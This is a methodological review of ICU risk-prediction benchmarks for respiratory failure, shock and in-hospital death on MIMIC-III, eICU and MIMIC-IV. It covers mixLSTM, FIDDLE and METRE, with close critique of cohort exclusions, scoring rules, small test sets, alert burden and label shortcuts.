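Oh and colleagues describe their models as predicting risk throughout the first 48 hours of an ICU stay, meaning that the models produce a risk score every hour from hour 1 to hour 48. The ARF and shock events they predict all come later. The ARF task excludes anyone who went onto a ventilator before hour 48, and the shock task excludes anyone who received a vasopressor before then. The label records whether the event happened at any time in the rest of the hospital stay.

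All three tasks keep the mortality benchmark's exclusions, including its 48-hour minimum stay. The table shows how the ARF task treats different patients.

| What happens to the patient | ARF label for all 48 predictions |
|---|---|
| Ventilation starts at hour 14 | Excluded |
| Ventilation starts at hour 47 | Excluded |
| Ventilation starts at hour 49 | Positive |
| Ventilation starts on day 12 | Positive |
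| Leaves the ICU at hour 40, never ventilated | Excluded |
| Leaves the ICU at hour 60, never ventilated | Negative |
| Dies at hour 60, never ventilated | Negative |

The invented woman with pneumonia would appear only in the mortality task. Staff might have wanted a warning before she needed ventilation at hour 14 and norepinephrine at hour 20, but both events came too early to count in the respiratory failure and shock tasks.

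| Task | ICU stays | Share positive | Positive stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARF | 3,789 | 6.01% | about 228 |
| Shock | 5,481 | 5.98% | about 328 |
| Death in hospital | 21,139 | 13.23% | 2,797 |

Oh and colleagues do not report how many stays each exclusion removed, but we can make a rough estimate. MetaVision accounts for about 44% of the adult stays in MIMIC-III. If the same share holds for the 21,139 stays in the mortality task, about 9,300 came from MetaVision. The ARF cohort has 3,789 stays, so the exclusions removed about 5,500, most of them probably because ventilation began before hour 48. On this estimate, about one in 25 patients who needed a ventilator first needed it after hour 48. For vasopressors, the figure is about one in 13. Many of the excluded patients must have arrived in the ICU already on a ventilator or a vasopressor, so no warning could have helped them, but the tasks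 still leave out the period when most of these treatments begin.

The exclusions cause a further problem for every prediction before hour 48. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, advise researchers never to define a cohort with information from after the moment of prediction. At hour 6, a nurse cannot know whether a patient will still be in the ICU at hour 48 or will need a ventilator before then, but the test includes only patients who stayed that long without needing one. The exclusions are fair for predictions made at hour 48, because by then staff know both facts.

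The choice makes sense for a study of how risk factors change over time, because every patient has a full 48 hours of data and Oh and colleagues expected trends to be more visible in longer stays. But the scores do not apply to a system that has to work for everyone who enters the unit.

### One label for 48 hours

To train their models, Oh and colleagues used target replication, which copies a patient's final label to every hour. Lipton, Elkan and colleagues (2015), in *Learning to Diagnose with LSTM Recurrent Neural Networks*, introduced it to ICU data in a study of 10,401 stays at a children's hospital, where an LSTM had to recognise 128 diagnoses from 13 clinical measurements. An LSTM that receives feedback only at the last hour has to learn to carry useful information across the whole stay before it can reduce its error. With target replication it receives feedback at every step. For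 a stay of T hours, Lipton and colleagues minimised

loss = α × (average loss over all T hours) + (1 − α) × (loss at the last hour)

where α is between 0 and 1 and sets how much the earlier hours count. The deep supervision in the 2019 mortality benchmark follows the same idea.

The technique suits a diagnosis better than a future event. A child with heart failure usually has it for the whole stay, so the copied label is correct at every hour. Suppose instead that a man in the training set for the ARF task goes onto a ventilator at hour 70. His label is positive from hour 1, when he may be breathing comfortably, through hour 48. The loss for a positive hour is −ln(p), where p is the predicted risk, so a score of 0.05 at hour 6 gives a loss of 3.0 and a score of 0.22 at hour 20 gives a loss of 1.5. Training pushes all 48 scores upwards, even though the event is 64 hours away at hour 6 and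 22 hours away at hour 48. The model learns which patients will need a ventilator at some point, but the labels don't train it to raise the score as the event approaches.

### An alert at any hour

Lipton and colleagues used only the last output when they tested their model. Oh and colleagues checked whether at least one of the 48 hourly scores exceeded the threshold. This amounts to computing AUROC and AUPR from each patient's highest score.

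Suppose the man is in the test set, and his score rises from 0.05 at hour 6 to a peak of 0.22 at hour 20, then falls to 0.15 by hour 48. He counts as a correct alert at a threshold of 0.20, 50 hours before ventilation, but as a miss at 0.25. If only the last score counted, he would be a miss at 0.20 too. Another patient, who never needs a ventilator, counts as a false alert at 0.20 if their score reaches 0.21 at hour 3, even if it then drops to 0.02 and stays low for the next 45 hours.

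Oh and colleagues argue that this resembles real use, since a doctor would receive an alert as soon as the score crossed the threshold. In that respect it is more realistic than a single prediction at hour 48, but it is also harder, because every patient who stays well has 48 chances to set off a false alarm. If each hour carried an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 38% of these patients would have at least one. Real scores change slowly from hour to hour, so the true figure would be lower, though still above 1%.

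The mortality results suggest how much the scoring rule affects AUROC. In the 2019 benchmark, a standard LSTM with deep supervision had an AUROC of 0.856 when it made one prediction at hour 48. The LSTM trained by Oh and colleagues had the same inputs and a test set of the same size, but scored 0.80 under the any-hour rule. The networks also differed in some training details, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap.

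Any-hour scoring credits an alert at hour 2 and one at hour 47 equally, and Oh and colleagues do not report when the alerts came. It also counts each patient once, whereas a real system might repeat an alert every hour until someone silenced it.

### Letting the weights change during the stay

The paper's central idea is that the same measurement can mean different things at different times. A patient who needs a lot of extra oxygen on arrival may simply be unstable after a difficult journey to the ICU. The same need two days later, after treatment, is more worrying. Oh and colleagues call this change in the relationship between measurements and outcome "temporal conditional shift".

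A standard LSTM applies the same weights at every hour. It can in principle track time in its memory and adjust, but it needs enough data to learn how. Oh and colleagues first tested this on artificial sequences of 30 steps, in which the correct output was a weighted combination of earlier inputs and the weights drifted at a controlled rate. With 1,000 training sequences, the LSTM's error grew with faster drift, while the error of a network with separate weights for every step stayed steady. When the drift was slow or absent, the LSTM had the lower error. With much more training data, the LSTM's error approached zero even under drift.

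A network with separate weights for each of the 48 hours of an ICU stay would have to learn 48 times as many weights. Oh and colleagues' shiftLSTM is one compromise. It divides the stay into K blocks, each with its own weights. With K = 2, the network has one set for hours 1 to 24 and another for hours 25 to 48. However, the weights then change abruptly at hour 25, with no matching change in the patient's physiology.

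Their main proposal, mixLSTM, learns K complete sets of weights and blends them in different proportions each hour. If W1 to WK are the sets, the weights at hour t are

W(t) = λ1(t) × W1 + λ2(t) × W2 + … + λK(t) × WK

Each λ is at least 0, and the λs for any one hour add up to 1. The network blends its constant terms the same way and learns the λs during training along with its other parameters. Suppose K = 2, and the weight on inspired oxygen is 0.2 in the first set and 0.6 in the second. If the blend at hour 5 is 80% of the first set and 20% of the second, the weight is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28. If the blend at hour 40 is 10% and 90%, the weight is 0.56, so the same reading counts twice as much as it did at hour 5.

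The blend mostly changed smoothly, although nothing in the method forces it to. With two sets, one dominated at the start of the stay and the other near hour 48. For ARF and shock, the blend peaked early before changing gradually. A high fraction of inspired oxygen raised the predicted risk of all three outcomes, and its influence grew over the two days. The same was true of a fast heart rate for ARF and shock. Oh and colleagues also scrambled one input at a time to see how far the AUROC fell. For ARF, a component of the coma scale mattered most at first, and breathing rate mattered most later.

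The blend depends only on the hours since ICU admission, so it is the same for every patient at a given hour. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness, since people reach the ICU at different stages of illness. At hour 5, one patient may be starting to decline while another is in the third day of decline. They also suspect that drugs, which their inputs omit, might show stronger changes over time than vital signs.

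### The results

Oh and colleagues compared mixLSTM with seven other networks. The feedforward network processes each hour independently of earlier ones. Versions with a clock receive the time since admission as an extra input, either as a plain number or as a set of wave-like values. HyperLSTM uses a second, smaller LSTM to adjust the main network's weights every hour. The table gives AUROC with 95% intervals from 1,000 resamples of the test set.

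| Model | ARF | Shock | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 0.57 (0.45–0.67) | 0.60 (0.52–0.68) | 0.80 (0.77–0.82) |
| Feedforward network, clock | 0.58 (0.46–0.68) | 0.56 (0.47–0.64) | 0.79 (0.77–0.82) |
| LSTM | 0.47 (0.35–0.58) | 0.59 (0.49–0.69) | 0.80 (0.78–0.83) |
| LSTM, clock | 0.42 (0.30–0.54) | 0.62 (0.53–0.70) | 0.81 (0.79–0.83) |
| LSTM, wave-like clock | 0.48 (0.35–0.61) | 0.60 (0.50–0.69) | 0.82 (0.80–0.85) |
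| HyperLSTM | 0.57 (0.44–0.68) | 0.63 (0.54–0.72) | 0.82 (0.80–0.84) |
| shiftLSTM | 0.61 (0.49–0.70) | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) | 0.81 (0.79–0.84) |
| mixLSTM | 0.72 (0.62–0.80) | 0.67 (0.58–0.76) | 0.83 (0.81–0.85) |

The AUPRs give a less flattering picture of the two new tasks.

| Task | Chance level | LSTM | mixLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARF | about 0.06 | 0.04 (0.02–0.07) | 0.15 (0.06–0.27) |
| Shock | about 0.06 | 0.09 (0.05–0.16) | 0.10 (0.06–0.16) |
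| Death | about 0.12 | 0.39 (0.33–0.43) | 0.45 (0.40–0.50) |

mixLSTM had the highest AUROC on all three tasks. On ARF, the standard LSTM ranked patients no better than chance. For shock, the AUPR of the best model was only slightly above that of the LSTM, and the lower end of its interval was at the chance level.

### About 33 patients

The ARF test set has 549 stays, about 33 of them positive at the cohort's event rate of 6.01%. The shock test set has 786 stays, about 47 of them positive, and the mortality test set has 374 deaths.

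AUROC is an average over the positive patients. With 33 of them, moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would raise a model's ARF score by about 0.03. The 0.04 difference between HyperLSTM and shiftLSTM on ARF is therefore equivalent to moving little more than one patient, and the 0.25 difference between the LSTM and mixLSTM is equivalent to moving about eight. On shock, the LSTM and mixLSTM differ by 0.08, which is equivalent to moving about four patients. On the mortality task, moving one patient would change the score by less than 0.003.

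mixLSTM's improvement over the LSTM on ARF is statistically significant, since their intervals do not overlap. Its interval also lies just above those of the two LSTMs with a clock. It overlaps the intervals of HyperLSTM, shiftLSTM and both feedforward networks, so the order of these models could easily change with another set of patients. For shock, all eight intervals overlap.

The intervals for death also overlap, but there can still be a real difference when the models score the same patients. Comparing the models within each resample, as in the 2019 benchmark, would be more sensitive. In that benchmark, an AUROC difference of 0.014 was significant on a mortality test set of this size, so the difference of 0.03 between the LSTM and mixLSTM would probably be significant too. Oh and colleagues report no such comparison. They call the improvement over the LSTM significant in their introduction,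 but say in their results that the differences are not significant in every case.

Even for ARF, changing risk factors probably do not explain the gap. The feedforward network also uses the same weights at every hour, yet it scored 0.57 against the LSTM's 0.47, so shared weights alone do not explain why the LSTM failed. A simpler explanation is that the LSTM had too few cases to learn from. If the training set had the usual 70% of the stays, it contained about 160 positive patients, while an LSTM with a memory of 100 numbers has about 70,000 weights to fit on these inputs.

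But a shortage of data does not obviously favour mixLSTM, which has even more weights. Oh and colleagues also trained both networks on random subsets of the mortality data, from 250 to 11,000 stays. mixLSTM did better throughout, but its lead was small when there was little training data. Yet its lead is largest on the ARF task, which has little training data. Either the risk factors for ARF change unusually strongly over time, or part of the lead is luck. Luck could have affected the result at several points. The team tried 20 random starting points and several settings for the ARF and shock models and kept the ones that did best on a validation set, which would have had only about as many positive patients as the test set.

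The same caution applies to the finding that the coma scale matters first for ARF and breathing rate later, because that finding comes from scrambling the inputs of the same 33 or so positive patients.

It would have helped to include logistic regression, which came close to the best LSTMs in the mortality benchmark and often works better with few cases. Repeating the ARF task with different divisions of the patients into training and test sets would also have shown how much the scores vary by chance. According to *Missingness as Signal* (2026), research on ICU data has expanded to Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, and to general-purpose networks for time series. These newer networks would not remove the uncertainty caused by such a small test set, because they would still have to rank the same 33 patients.

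### Alerts per 1,000 patients

The practical meaning of an AUROC of 0.72 for the staff who receive the alerts depends on the threshold, and Oh and colleagues do not report results at particular thresholds. The figures below are therefore illustrative. They use the event rates of the two cohorts and assume that the scores of positive and negative patients follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to give the reported AUROC.

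| Task and AUROC | Events flagged | False-positive rate | True alerts per 1,000 | False alerts per 1,000 | Events missed | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARF, 0.72 | 30% | 9% | 18 | 85 | 42 | 17% |
| ARF, 0.72 | 60% | 28% | 36 | 263 | 24 | 12% |
| ARF, 0.72 | 80% | 51% | 48 | 479 | 12 | 9% |
| Death, 0.83 | 60% | 14% | 79 | 122 | 53 | 39% |

At the middle ARF threshold, staff would receive an alert for 299 of every 1,000 patients, and 36 of those 299 would later go onto a ventilator. Alerts for patients picked at random would be right 6% of the time. The model's alerts are right twice as often, but seven out of eight are still false. At the same sensitivity, the death model's alerts are right much more often, partly because it ranks patients better and partly because death is more than twice as common in its cohort as ventilation is in the ARF cohort.

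Even these figures are uncertain because the test set is small. Flagging 60% of the ARF cases would produce about 400 false alerts per 1,000 patients if the true AUROC were 0.62, the lower end of the interval, and about 160 if it were 0.80, the upper end.

Whether 263 false alerts for 36 true ones is acceptable depends on the burden of responding. By the net benefit formula, alerting at this threshold is better than not alerting only if the unit would accept at least seven false alarms for each true one. If it would accept more than about 28, treating every patient as high risk would be better. A unit could accept a ratio in that range if the response were a quick bedside check. However, the earliest possible event is at hour 48, so a nurse who responds to an alert at hour 10 is checking a patient who will not need a ventilator for at least another 38 hours. The nurse may find nothing yet,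 and the alert does not indicate when to check again.

In a working ICU, the model would also score the patients the task excludes. Some would go onto a ventilator within hours, and an alert for them could be correct and useful. Others would leave the unit in good health on the second day, and any alert for them would be false. The PPV could therefore be higher or lower than 12%. Tang and colleagues later moved the ARF and shock predictions to hours 4 and 12 to include many more of the early events.

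## The 2020 redesign with predictions at 4 and 12 hours

In *Democratizing EHR analyses with FIDDLE* (2020), Tang, Davarmanesh and colleagues moved the predictions of respiratory failure and shock to hour 4 or hour 12 of the ICU stay. Three members of the team had also worked on the 2019 tasks. The team used the new tasks to demonstrate FIDDLE, a program that turns raw hospital records into inputs for machine learning, and says it was not trying to train the best possible models.

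### How FIDDLE prepares a record

The 2019 benchmark used 17 hand-picked variables. FIDDLE (Flexible Data-Driven Pipeline) starts from nearly everything in the database except free text: vital signs, laboratory results, drugs, fluids, procedures and the observations that nurses chart. It reads these data from one long table, whose columns hold the patient's ID, the time, the variable's name and its value, and then processes them in three steps.

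FIDDLE first filters the data by deleting everything recorded after the prediction time and any variable that appears in very few stays. Tang and colleagues set the limit for MIMIC-III at 0.1%, so in a cohort of 15,873 stays FIDDLE would delete a drug given in only 15 stays.

The second step transforms what remains into yes-or-no columns for each hour. FIDDLE sorts the values of a numerical variable into five ranges that hold roughly equal numbers of recordings, and gives each range its own column. In an example from the paper, a patient receives 3 units of insulin as a drug push (a single quick dose) an hour and a half after admission. With a prediction at hour 4, the insulin columns look like this:

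| Hour | Insulin used | 1–2 units | 3–4 units | 5–6 units | 7–8 units | Over 8 units | Intravenous | Drug push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2–3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3–4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FIDDLE processes six vital signs in more detail because staff record them more than once an hour on average. These are heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, oxygen saturation, and systolic and diastolic blood pressure. For each, FIDDLE carries the last value forward into hours without a measurement and adds the hour's minimum, maximum and mean, an indicator of whether staff took a measurement, and the time since the last actual measurement.

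The last step is another filter, which removes columns that are almost always 0 or almost always 1 and merges columns that carry the same information. For example, it drops "female" because that column is the exact opposite of "male".

The 2019 benchmark gives the invented woman with pneumonia a normal pH of 7.4 until her only blood gas test, in hour 9. FIDDLE fills in no normal value, so her pH columns hold only zeros in every hour except that one. It does not carry the low result forward either, so an LSTM that predicts at hour 12 has to keep the result in its memory. FIDDLE's ranges also hide extremes. The top age range is "over 80", so a patient of 81 looks the same as one of 95, and a dangerously low blood pressure can share a range with a moderately low one.

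FIDDLE produced between 4,143 and 7,403 features for each MIMIC-III task. Most have a separate value for each hour, so the number of inputs is larger. Tjandra and Wiens (2023), in *Leveraging an Alignment Set in Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, reused the 4-hour data and counted 16,278 inputs per stay for ARF, more than the number of stays in the cohort. With so many inputs, logistic regression could fit coincidental patterns in the training data, so Tang and colleagues added a penalty that keeps its weights small.

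### Five tasks and their patients

Tang and colleagues defined ARF and shock by treatment, much as in 2019, and made one prediction per stay. A stay is positive if the treatment starts at any time after the prediction. The table shows how they selected the four cohorts.

| | ARF, hour 4 | Shock, hour 4 | ARF, hour 12 | Shock, hour 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult MetaVision stays | 23,593 | 23,593 | 23,593 | 23,593 |
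| Died before the prediction | 94 | 94 | 274 | 274 |
| Discharged before the prediction | 98 | 98 | 259 | 259 |
| Stays still under way | 23,401 | 23,401 | 23,060 | 23,060 |
| Event had already happened | 7,528 | 4,059 | 8,886 | 5,472 |
| Cohort | 15,873 | 19,342 | 14,174 | 17,588 |

Almost a third of the patients had already gone onto a ventilator by hour 4, many presumably in the operating theatre or emergency department.

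The redesign fixes the main fault of the 2019 tasks, which selected patients using events up to hour 48 and then scored predictions from earlier hours. The new tasks exclude patients based only on whether they are still in the unit and whether treatment has begun, both of which a nurse would know at the time of the prediction. The woman with pneumonia, whom the 2019 ARF and shock tasks left out, now counts as positive in all four cohorts because her ventilation starts at hour 14 and her norepinephrine at hour 20.

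The redesign requires no gap between prediction and event. A patient who goes onto a ventilator five minutes after hour 4 counts as a positive case, as does one who does so a week later, although an alert would barely help the first patient. *A Multidatabase ExTRaction PipEline (METRE) for Facile Cross Validation in Critical Care* (2023) rebuilt the same tasks with a six-hour gap.

The fifth task is death in hospital, predicted at hour 48. It uses the 2019 benchmark's cohort without the 12,562 stays from the older CareVue system, leaving 8,577 of the original 21,139 stays. *Democratizing EHR Analyses* (Sjoding, Tang and colleagues, 2019), an early account of the project, reports a death rate of 10.4% in the test set of 1,264 stays, or about 131 deaths, compared with 374 in the benchmark's test set.

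### Simple models do almost as well

Tang and colleagues trained logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM and a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small pattern detectors along the hours of a stay. They also trained all four on inputs from another program, MIMIC-Extract.

In *MIMIC-Extract*, Wang, McDermott and colleagues (2020) relied more on medical knowledge. They grouped the database's many codes by hand into 104 vital signs and laboratory tests, so that heart rate, for instance, has one name whichever bedside system recorded it. Their program averages the values within each hour and corrects or deletes implausible measurements, which were less than 0.1% of the total. They left out prescriptions because a patient may never receive a drug that a doctor has ordered. Because all this work is specific to MIMIC-III, the program does not readily run on other databases.

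The table gives AUROC with 95% intervals from 1,000 resamples of the test set.

| Task | FIDDLE, logistic regression | FIDDLE, LSTM | MIMIC-Extract, random forest | MIMIC-Extract, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARF, hour 4 | 0.817 (0.792–0.839) | 0.827 (0.801–0.846) | 0.821 (0.799–0.843) | 0.796 (0.770–0.822) |
| ARF, hour 12 | 0.757 (0.720–0.789) | 0.771 (0.737–0.802) | 0.747 (0.709–0.782) | 0.700 (0.661–0.736) |
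| Shock, hour 4 | 0.825 (0.803–0.846) | 0.824 (0.803–0.845) | 0.824 (0.801–0.845) | 0.801 (0.778–0.825) |
| Shock, hour 12 | 0.792 (0.758–0.824) | 0.792 (0.759–0.823) | 0.778 (0.742–0.812) | 0.753 (0.717–0.791) |
| Death, hour 48 | 0.856 (0.821–0.888) | 0.868 (0.835–0.897) | 0.852 (0.821–0.882) | 0.837 (0.803–0.867) |

On the four ARF and shock tasks, logistic regression with FIDDLE's features had an AUROC at most 0.014 below the LSTM's. Sjoding and colleagues had already found no significant difference between any two of their models on these tasks, though all of them beat a standard early warning score. The deep networks did somewhat better at predicting death, where the CNN had the highest AUROC of all, 0.886 (0.854–0.916).

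Whether FIDDLE beats MIMIC-Extract depends on the model. The two LSTMs differ by 0.071 on ARF at hour 12, and their intervals do not quite overlap. But MIMIC-Extract's random forest did much better than its LSTM, and on ARF at hour 4 it came within 0.006 of the best FIDDLE model. Tang and colleagues describe the two programs as comparable. Thousands of automatic features ranked patients about as well as 104 variables chosen and cleaned by hand, and took less manual work.

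Using more variables than the 17 in the 2019 benchmark seems to help. Sjoding and colleagues ran the benchmark's model on the same MetaVision patients and got an AUROC of 0.839 for death, significantly below the 0.868 of their LSTM. Since logistic regression with FIDDLE's features reached 0.856, more than half of the LSTM's gain may come from the extra data.

Tang and colleagues also checked calibration. In their plots for acute respiratory failure (ARF) at hour 12, all four models were similarly well calibrated. Tang and colleagues did not choose alert thresholds or measure how long before the event a warning would come.

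### Why the score falls between hour 4 and hour 12

The LSTM's AUROC for ARF falls from 0.827 at hour 4 to 0.771 at hour 12, and its AUPR falls from 0.664 (0.623–0.703) to 0.326 (0.267–0.397), even though the model has three times as many hours of data by then. The AUPR for shock also falls, from 0.541 to 0.314.

This is probably because the 12-hour task excludes the easiest cases. The cohort counts imply that between 1,358 and 1,699 patients in the 4-hour cohort went onto a ventilator before hour 12. (The number is a range because 341 stays ended between the two prediction times.) A patient who is an hour or two from ventilation may already be breathing fast on a lot of oxygen, and staff may have started a sedative. The 12-hour task covers only later events, in patients who have managed without a ventilator for half a day.

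These scores therefore don't show that hour 4 is the better time to run a model. To find out, researchers would have to compare the two predictions on the same patients, for example by scoring the hour-4 model only on those still off the ventilator at hour 12.

AUPR also falls because the event becomes rarer. *How to Leverage Multimodal EHR Data for Better Medical Predictions?* (Yang and Wu, 2021), which used the 12-hour cohort, allows a rough estimate of the event rates. One of its models, which had only fixed information such as age and sex, ranked patients a little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.600 and an AUPR of 0.151. Because a random ranking has an AUPR equal to the event rate, the rate at hour 12 is probably near 10%, or about 1,400 patients. Adding those who went onto a ventilator between hours 4 and 12 gives a rate of 17 to 20% at hour 4.

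Tjandra and Wiens list a rate of only about 4.5% for the 4-hour cohort, or some 710 patients. This is hard to reconcile with the cohort counts, which imply that at least roughly twice that many had already gone onto a ventilator by hour 12.

To separate the effects of the lower event rate and the lower AUROC, we can again assume that the scores of positive and negative patients follow two bell curves of equal width. With an AUROC of 0.83, the AUPR would be about 0.59 at an event rate of 20% and 0.42 at 10%. If the AUROC also fell to 0.77, the AUPR would be 0.31. On these assumptions, the lower event rate accounts for more than half of the fall in AUPR.

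For the same reason, the 2020 results can't be read as progress over 2019. For ARF, the LSTM of Oh and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.47, against 0.827 for the LSTM of Tang and colleagues. But the 2019 task covered only events after hour 48 and used far fewer inputs and the any-hour scoring rule. It also had only about 33 positive test patients, while the new test set of 2,358 stays had about 200 by the lowest estimate from the cohort counts. Because all of these changed at once, we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in AUROC.

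### The same ranking at a lower event rate

Tang and colleagues repeated all five tasks on eICU, a database from many US hospitals. After excluding hospitals with no ventilation records, they had 138,840 stays for the ARF task at hour 4. The table compares the LSTMs.

| Task | AUROC, MIMIC-III | AUROC, eICU | AUPR, MIMIC-III | AUPR, eICU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARF, hour 4 | 0.827 | 0.833 | 0.664 | 0.296 |
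| ARF, hour 12 | 0.771 | 0.803 | 0.326 | 0.216 |
| Shock, hour 4 | 0.824 | 0.853 | 0.541 | 0.356 |
| Shock, hour 12 | 0.792 | 0.816 | 0.314 | 0.199 |
| Death, hour 48 | 0.868 | 0.841 | 0.510 | 0.435 |

For ARF at hour 4, the two models rank patients equally well, but the AUPR in eICU is less than half that in MIMIC-III. The eICU interval (0.272–0.322) is far below the MIMIC-III interval.

A difference in event rates could produce this gap by itself. Take an event rate of 20% for MIMIC-III, close to the estimate above, and assume 5% for eICU, where the cohort counts leave the true rate very uncertain. Give both models an AUROC of 0.83 and bell-curve scores, and set the threshold to catch 60% of the events. Each model then flags 13.7% of the patients who never need a ventilator. At an event rate of 20%,

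PPV = 0.20 × 0.60 / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.137) = 0.52

and at 5% the same formula gives 0.19.

| Event rate | True alerts per 1,000 patients | False alerts per 1,000 | PPV | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 109 | 52% | 0.59 |
| 5% | 30 | 130 | 19% | 0.28 |

An intensive care unit would need its own event rate to estimate its likely alert burden, and could not use the positive predictive value from another hospital's study.

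Missing records may also contribute to the lower AUPR in eICU. Tang and colleagues excluded hospitals that had no ventilation records, but a hospital that recorded only some of its ventilation would stay in the data. Its unrecorded cases would count as negative, so a correct alert for one of them would count as a false alarm.

Tang and colleagues trained new models on eICU patients and tested them on other eICU patients, so the eICU results don't test the Boston models. FIDDLE also picks its columns and ranges separately for each database and doesn't try to match variables between hospitals. The similar AUROCs are good evidence that the method works when a team retrains it on new data. They provide little evidence of how a model trained in Boston would perform in another hospital, and Tang and colleagues describe that kind of transfer as an open problem.

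### Patients with a do-not-resuscitate order

Tang and colleagues found that their MIMIC-III models predicted a lower risk of ARF for patients with a do-not-resuscitate order. Under such an order, staff do not attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart or breathing stops. Patients who have one are often very ill, and there is no reason to think that it protects their lungs.

The result is explained by the ARF task's label, which records positive-pressure ventilation. Many patients who refuse resuscitation also refuse a breathing tube. If their lungs fail, they may receive oxygen and drugs for comfort and die without going onto a ventilator, in which case the task counts them as negative.

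Suppose 100 patients have equally bad respiratory failure, and 20 of them have a do-not-resuscitate order. Staff ventilate 64 of the 80 without an order (80%) and 5 of the 20 with one (25%), perhaps through a mask. The odds of ventilation are 4 to 1 without an order and 1 to 3 with one. A logistic regression that uses ventilation as its label and fits these rates exactly will divide a patient's odds by 12 if there is an order. It will give a risk of 80% for a patient without an order and 25% for a patient with one, even though their lungs are in the same state.

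Both predictions are correct according to the label. Tang and colleagues point out that the order improves the model's accuracy for these patients, but it does not necessarily make the model more useful. A unit that set its alert threshold at 50% would get no alert for the second patient, who might still need a change of oxygen, relief from breathlessness or a conversation with the family. The lower score is reasonable, though, if the alert is meant only to prepare for intubation.

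Deleting the order from the inputs might not solve the problem, because a model could recover some of the same information from a patient's age, morphine doses or the absence of routine blood tests. Excluding patients with treatment limits, such as those receiving only comfort care, would be more thorough, but Tang and colleagues did not try to do so because these patients are hard to identify reliably in both databases. Keeping them also allowed comparison with earlier studies. The team acknowledges that this choice could make the tasks easier and the models less useful in practice.

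The effect is probably the opposite for the mortality task, where traces of a decision to give only comfort care raise the predicted risk and make the deaths that follow easy to predict.

Tang and colleagues could find the shortcut because FIDDLE's columns have readable names. They warn that a model with thousands of inputs may contain other shortcuts, including variables that only make sense in one hospital. For example, the MIMIC-III features include ID numbers for ICU locations. A model could learn that patients in one unit often go onto a ventilator, which would be useless or misleading at other hospitals.

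### Adding notes and correcting labels

In 2021 Tang and colleagues released the processed data for all five tasks, and PhysioNet now lists 135 publications that cite it. Some of the later work adds nurses' and doctors' notes, which FIDDLE does not use. Yang and Wu combined FIDDLE's features for ARF at hour 12 with notes from the same 12 hours, processed with the language model ClinicalBERT. They tried four networks for the measurements. For each, they built one version that treats the measurements as the main source and adjusts them using the notes, and one that does the reverse. The table gives AUROCs.

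| Network for the measurements | Measurements only | Notes added, measurements as main source | Notes added, notes as main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.772 |
| CNN | 0.767 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| Star-Transformer | 0.768 | 0.687 | 0.687 |
| Transformer | 0.749 | 0.695 | 0.730 |

The best combination raised the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.792 and the AUPR from 0.336 to 0.350, but five of the eight combinations did worse than the same network without notes. Notes alone reached an AUROC of only 0.692. Yang and Wu attribute this to ARF being an emergency, which recent measurements are likely to reveal before anyone writes it down.

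The evidence that notes help here is thin. Yang and Wu give no confidence intervals, and the gain of 0.020 comes from the best of the eight kinds of combination they tried. Tang and colleagues' confidence interval for their LSTM, on a test set of about the same size, was 0.737 to 0.802, which includes the new score. ClinicalBERT's developers had also trained it on MIMIC-III notes, which may have included notes about the test patients, though not their ARF labels. *Automated Fusion of Multimodal Electronic Health Records for Better Medical Predictions* (2024) applied the same approach to ARF and shock at hour 12 and death at hour 48. It used Yang and Wu's eight combinations as baselines for networks designed by an automatic search.

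Tjandra and Wiens looked at a different weakness, the labels, and asked how well a model can learn if many of its training labels are wrong and the errors depend on the patient. Their method needs a small set of patients with verified outcomes. One network learns from this set to estimate how likely each remaining label is to be correct. A second network learns to predict the outcome, with less weight on labels that are probably wrong. The method gives extra weight to groups of patients with more label errors so that it does not ignore them.

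For the experiments on ARF and shock at hour 4, Tjandra and Wiens treated the MIMIC-III labels as true and deliberately flipped some of them. In their main tests, they flipped 20% of the labels for white patients and 40% for other patients. They kept correct labels for 2% of the training patients, or about 250 stays for ARF. They scored each model by the harmonic mean of its AUROC and a measure of how similar its error rates were in the two groups, which stays low if either is low. Their method scored 0.84 on ARF, and the best of the existing methods scored 0.81.

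This shows that a small number of checked labels can undo much of the damage from artificial errors. It does not show how many ARF labels in MIMIC-III are wrong, because the experiment treats them all as correct. The artificial errors also came from a random formula applied to each patient's features, whereas real errors have causes, such as a patient refusing a breathing tube. If doctors read about 250 charts and recorded whose lungs had actually failed, the method could in principle learn that a negative label is unreliable for a patient with a do-not-resuscitate order, provided the 250 included enough of these patients.

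## Adding a gap before the event and testing on other hospitals

In the 2020 tasks, an event counted even if it began minutes after the prediction, and Tang and colleagues never tested their Boston-trained models on patients from elsewhere. Liao and Voldman addressed both problems in *A Multidatabase ExTRaction PipEline (METRE) for Facile Cross Validation in Critical Care*. The METRE program extracts the same variables in the same format from eICU and MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, so a model trained on one database can run unchanged on the other. Liao and Voldman used it to rebuild all five tasks with a six-hour gap before the event.

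### Which patients the gap removes

The gap prevents a model from getting credit for an alert that comes when staff are already preparing the treatment. METRE counts a patient as positive only if the event begins after the observation window and the gap. For a prediction at hour 4, the event must begin after hour 10. METRE excludes patients whose event falls in the gap and counts as negative only those who never have the event during the stay.

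METRE's default cohort also requires an ICU stay of more than 24 hours and less than 240. The table compares the two sets of rules for ARF at hour 4.

| What happens to the patient | 2020 task | METRE |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilation starts at hour 3 | Excluded | Excluded |
| Ventilation starts at hour 5 | Positive | Excluded |
| Ventilation starts at hour 14, ICU stay of 9 days | Positive | Positive |
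| Ventilation starts at hour 14, ICU stay of 12 days | Positive | Excluded |
| Leaves the ICU at hour 20, never ventilated | Negative | Excluded |
| Leaves the ICU at hour 60, never ventilated | Negative | Negative |

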